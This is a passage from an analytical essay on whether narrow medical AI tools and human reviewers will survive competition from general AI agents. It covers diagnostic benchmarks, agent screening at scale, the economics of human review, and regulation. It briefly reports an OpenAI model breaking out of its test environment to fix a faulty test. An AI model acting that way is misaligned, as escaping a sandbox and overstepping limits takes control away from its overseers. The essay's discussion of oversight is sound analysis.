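The paper counts CAIS as an example of bounded services. This fits Drexler's translation system well, but his report also includes agents that act in the world. The proposals leave people with quite different jobs:

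| Proposal | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Works out and explains options | Decide and act |
| Scientist AI | Explains data, answers questions and helps to block dangerous actions | Ask questions, set limits and decide what to do |
| Bounded services | Plan, forecast, check and monitor | Keep control of goals, permissions and actions |
| Open agency | Proposes, criticizes, carries out and monitors plans | Set goals, then choose and revise plans |
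| CAIS | Performs almost any task, including developing new services | Guide applications and make strategic decisions |

CAIS probably leaves people the least to do. Drexler thinks basic AI research could advance quickly with very little human involvement, because a better training method has no direct effect on the world until someone uses it. People would guide and monitor the research from outside and concentrate on the applications. But a flaw in a widely used training method could affect thousands of services at once.

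Keeping people in charge of actions doesn't guarantee that they control the result. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that a system that only gives advice can still shape what people believe and which options they consider. People may also stop checking the advice, and biased or overconfident advice can do harm on a large scale.

A manager choosing between three AI-written plans may have nothing to check them against, whereas a radiologist has the scan. Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could skim a list of options, all presumably excellent, and make a "quick, gut choice". That leader would have very little control over what happened, despite having the final say.

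## Will the narrow models and the human in charge survive competition?

Under competition, a general model could replace the narrow models in a composite system, or software could replace the person who combines their outputs. Either can happen without the other. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a case instead of using several separate programs has replaced the narrow models but still makes the decision. A hospital that lets software run eleven narrow detectors and send the report straight to the surgeons still uses narrow models, but no person combines their outputs.

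Losing the specialists makes a system harder to test. Losing the integrator removes the last check before something happens to the patient.

### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is probably the best-known argument that bounded tools will lose to agents. It responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for tool AI, meaning AI that gives advice but doesn't act. Branwen thinks agents will be better both at getting things done and at learning.

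The first advantage is largely speed. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process can save no more than the time that part takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in each high-frequency trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the firm's speed, and a rival without the person doesn't have this limit. As the software gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the firm gains more by removing them. It might remove them even if the replacement is worse in other respects.

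Branwen also describes chess games in which both players had computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

Branwen argues that agents learn better because they can choose what to find out next. A medical trial that analyzes results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed plan would require. Similarly, a model can choose which data to train on or which source to consult. An agent should also do at least as well as a tool if it has enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, because it can always limit itself to answering questions.

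The logical argument leaves out what buyers want. A hospital gains nothing if its appendicitis program can also cancel operations, and it would have to make sure the program never did. The point about learning is stronger, but much of the benefit doesn't require the finished product to act. A company can let software choose which scans to learn from and then sell a program that only sends flags.

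*Tools want to become agents* adds a reason why planning tools may become agents. Someone who asks an AI for the best plan usually wants the plan to make good use of the available resources, which include the AI itself. If hospital managers ask a model how to cut waiting times, its best plan may well be to put the same model in charge of bookings. The model needs no hidden goal to suggest this, and the managers may have good reasons to agree.

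### What favors bounded tools

Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together could slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. These constraints are strong in medicine. The FDA refused this year to exempt even experienced makers of diagnostic software from review. A hospital that let software sign its reports would also have no licensed doctor accountable for them.

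Speed is usually worth less in radiology than in trading. Suppose an emergency visit lasts five hours and the radiologist spends ten minutes reading the scan. Removing the radiologist would shorten the visit by about 3%. But if two of those five hours are spent waiting for a free radiologist, removing the radiologist would shorten the visit by about 43%. Branwen's argument is therefore strongest in hospitals that are short of radiologists, where radiologists also have the least time to check anything.

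More generally, Branwen seems right about decisions that come too fast for a person, or whose mistakes do little harm or harm somebody other than the buyer. The reply holds where the law names a responsible person and the buyer pays for serious mistakes. Even there, the law may keep a person signing off on decisions without ensuring that they use their own judgment. Branwen cites signs that heavy demand was turning the people who oversaw US military drones into rubber stamps. A radiologist who expects jurors to punish disagreement with an AI could also start approving its findings without scrutiny.

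### Can general models do the specialists' work?

A team at Kobe University tested six vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text, on 247 chest X-rays. Of these, 154 showed one lung nodule each, with an average size of 17 mm. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* gives the sensitivities and specificities, which work out as follows:

| Model | Reported a nodule when there was one | Reported a nodule when there was none |
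|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Rad | 27.3% | 29.0% |
| RadVLM | 11.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| MedGemma-4b | 5.2% | 0% |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.6% | 4.3% |

The models performed even worse than their low sensitivities suggest. LLaVA-Rad found the most nodules, but it reported nodules slightly more often on X-rays that had none than on X-rays that had them. Only RadVLM and MedGemma did better than guessing.

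However, this is weak evidence that specialist models are safe from competition. The models tested were small or old, and none was close to the strongest general models of late 2026. Several were themselves built for medical images. The researchers asked five of them for a "concise report" without mentioning nodules, and gave the sixth no text prompt, so a model might have left out something it could have found if asked. They also didn't test any dedicated nodule software on the same X-rays.

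The best evidence for general models comes from a very different task, medical diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. The 304 test cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for their difficulty. MAI-DxO was right on about 83% of them. Doctors were right on 36% when they could look things up and 22% when they couldn't.

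The system or doctor starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A second AI model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only what the system or doctor asks for. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same system, explains that the Gatekeeper replies in plain language. It invents plausible results for tests that the original case doesn't mention, so that a missing result doesn't hint at the diagnosis.

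The two tasks therefore have little in common. The Kobe models had to find a small spot in an image. MAI-DxO receives its findings in words, after somebody has read the scan, and has to decide what they mean and what to ask next. It could do this well and still be unable to detect a nodule in an image. MAI-DxO's success threatens the doctor who combines the findings more than the narrow models that produce them. A future version could order a CT scan, get flags from eleven narrow models and use them to continue the diagnosis.

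### Software in the coordinating role

MAI-DxO looks a little like the collections of services in Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, but one general model plays all five of its roles. The first role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, the second chooses tests, the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency.

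*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), describes a patient with weak legs, frequent falls, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5, working alone, focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and did not find the cause. MAI-DxO connected the gum problems with earlier stomach surgery and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

The same article gives the results with and without the five roles:

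| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with reference sources | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO and a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the general model, as Yesil (2026) also points out in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*. Dividing the work into roles added 4.3 points. In the earlier report it added an average of 11 points across many models, with the largest gains for weak ones, but only 3.3 points for o3, the strongest model tested. This division may therefore add less accuracy as models improve, though it still saved a good deal of money.

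The 83% can't be taken as a rate for ordinary patients. None of the journal's cases involved a healthy person, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. The doctors in both studies were mainly generalists working alone, who would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The *Science* study partly addresses the objection about the journal's cases with a second set of 325 emergency patients, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. In a separate study, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct emergency diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

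So far, people supervise these systems when they are used with real patients. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft will next test its system in emergency waiting rooms at a Boston hospital. Patients will talk directly to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments of which patients are most urgent with doctors' independent assessments. At the same hospital, 98 patients described their symptoms to Google's AMIE system before an appointment while a doctor watched each conversation live.

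General models can also enter a hospital less conspicuously, without replacing any narrow detector. In September OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect patient records to a version of ChatGPT, which clinicians can use to review test results and changes in medication. A doctor who reads only the model's summary has handed over part of the integrator's job, because the model's output determines which findings the doctor sees.

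### Agents outside medicine

In most other work, no rule requires a person to approve each decision. Consumer agents can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The user gives permission once and may see only the results. That is often reasonable for purchases, because the user can return a wrong one, but less reasonable for an email that reveals private information.

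The number of agents could grow quickly. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that nearly 2 billion could soon exist (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). This is an upper bound that assumes cheap models.

AI companies provide some of the clearest evidence that the human role is changing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on how much of the company's research AI performs. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from about 1% early in the year, and worked with people on more than 90% of it. These estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

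About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month, and they made more than a billion decisions. The company screens every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000.

At that scale, nobody can review every decision as a radiologist does. Spending one second on each of a billion decisions would take about 278,000 hours, or a month's work for more than 1,700 people. Only about 21,000 decisions are blocked, so two or three people could spend a minute on each in a month. But they would never see a harmful action that the screening had let through, so the quality of the screening would matter more than the quality of their review.

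AI still falls short on many whole jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two models averaged 65% on the scoring criteria. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that led Epoch's general index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. For now, someone has to finish or correct such work, but this practical reason to keep a person involved will weaken as the scores rise.

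### When does review stop paying for itself?

A simple model shows when a hospital would save money by dropping the human integrator. Let n be the number of cases, t the integrator's time per case and w the cost of an hour of that time. Let e be the share of cases in which the software makes a harmful error, c the share of those errors that the integrator catches, and H the average cost of an error that gets through. Review pays for itself if:

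n × t × w < n × e × c × H

Suppose a hospital takes 100,000 scans a year, and review takes five minutes per scan at $150 an hour. The review costs $1.25 million a year. If the integrator catches half the errors and each error that gets through costs $10,000, the result depends on the software's error rate:

| Harmful errors by the software | Harm prevented | Net benefit of review |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 million | $23.75 million |
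| 1% | $5 million | $3.75 million |
| 0.25% | $1.25 million | $0 |
| 0.1% | $0.5 million | −$0.75 million |

The number of cases cancels out, so a busier hospital has the same break-even point. It may still struggle to find enough reviewers, since reviewing 100,000 scans takes about five full-time staff.

People also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so better software can make review unprofitable sooner than the drop in its error rate alone would. If the integrator's catch rate fell from 50% to 20%, review would become unprofitable once the software's error rate dropped below 0.625%, rather than 0.25%.

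The formula leaves out the harm review does when the integrator overturns correct answers. MAI-DxO was wrong on about 17% of its hardest cases. Suppose a generalist reviewed 1,000 such cases, corrected 10% of the errors and overturned 5% of the right answers. The review would correct 17 diagnoses and introduce about 42 new errors, so it wouldn't be worth doing even if it cost nothing. A specialist might do much better, but the hospital would have to test that.

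In diagnosis, cutting the cost of tests may save more than cutting the integrator's pay. The doctors in Nori and colleagues' study spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case, or about $30 at the same hourly rate, while running the AI cost about $0.15. Both sums are small compared with the cost of the tests. The budget version of MAI-DxO saved nearly $2,500 per case compared with doctors who could look things up. A hospital might adopt it for that saving and keep a doctor to approve the result.

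Hospitals can choose to review only the scans that the software is most likely to get wrong. Suppose the software errs on 1.05% of the hardest fifth of scans and 0.05% of the rest, for an average of 0.25%. Reviewing every scan would only break even, but reviewing just the hard ones would cost $250,000 and prevent $1.05 million of harm. Competition may therefore reduce the integrator's job to the hard cases before it eliminates the job. Selective review works only if the hospital can identify those cases beforehand, and it can't do that when the software is confidently wrong.

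Whether review is worth its cost also depends on who bears the harm. If patients bear 90% of it and the hospital 10%, the hospital's break-even rate rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. Between those rates, review saves society more than it costs, but the hospital loses money on it. Liability could close that gap by making the hospital pay for more of the harm.

Liability works less well for disasters. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance per task of causing $10 billion of damage, and a reviewer would stop half of these disasters. Review is then worth $5 per task. A company with only $1 billion to lose would value it at $0.50, so it would skip a review that cost $1, however strict the liability rules were.

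### Policies to preserve bounded tools

In a 2025 essay, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argued for restricting AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three can still be very useful, such as an excellent protein-folding program, which has little generality. Aguirre proposed caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict liability for systems high in all three, meaning that a developer would pay for harm even if nobody could prove negligence.

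This targets the combination that worries people most and leaves narrow medical tools almost untouched. But all three properties come in degrees, so regulators would have to decide how much of each is too much. The properties can also change after a company releases the model. MAI-DxO consists of instructions and software placed around existing models, without further training, and Nori and colleagues ran it on models from six families. Anyone with access to a capable general model could also give it tools and let it run by itself. A rule that applies only to the original developer would miss these changes, while one that applies to every user would be very hard to enforce.

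Limits on computing power are easier to check because large data centers are conspicuous, but the limits become outdated. Stewart notes Epoch's finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology fell. If a future model can do the same work with a tenth of the computation, a fixed cap would allow models as capable as the ones it was meant to block.

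Rules on products also don't cover what companies do internally. The FDA can control the intended use of a program that is sold, but Anthropic was not selling its 30,000 agents. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data. That would help, but the access depends on the company's consent unless a law requires it.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that developers can't simply decide to make docile tools, because training AI to be more effective also makes it behave more like an agent. It mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. This is a serious objection to relying on a general model to behave as intended, but a much weaker one to using a program that can return only a score.

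*llms as a planning overhang* argues that if a government restricts agents while language models keep getting better at planning, the first person to break the rule could suddenly turn a very capable planner into an agent. The essay discusses speeding up work on agents so that they arrive while planners are still weak. That would mean accepting more danger now to avoid a sudden jump later, and it makes sense only if restrictions are bound to fail.

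Restrictions on particular uses look easier to enforce than a general ban. A regulator can inspect a hospital and require that a doctor decide before treatment begins, and a bank's supervisor can likewise inspect the bank and require that a person approve large payments. Such rules keep a person in charge where they apply, even if every competitor would prefer to go faster. The rules would also have to require enough time for review and regular tests with planted errors to keep that person effective.
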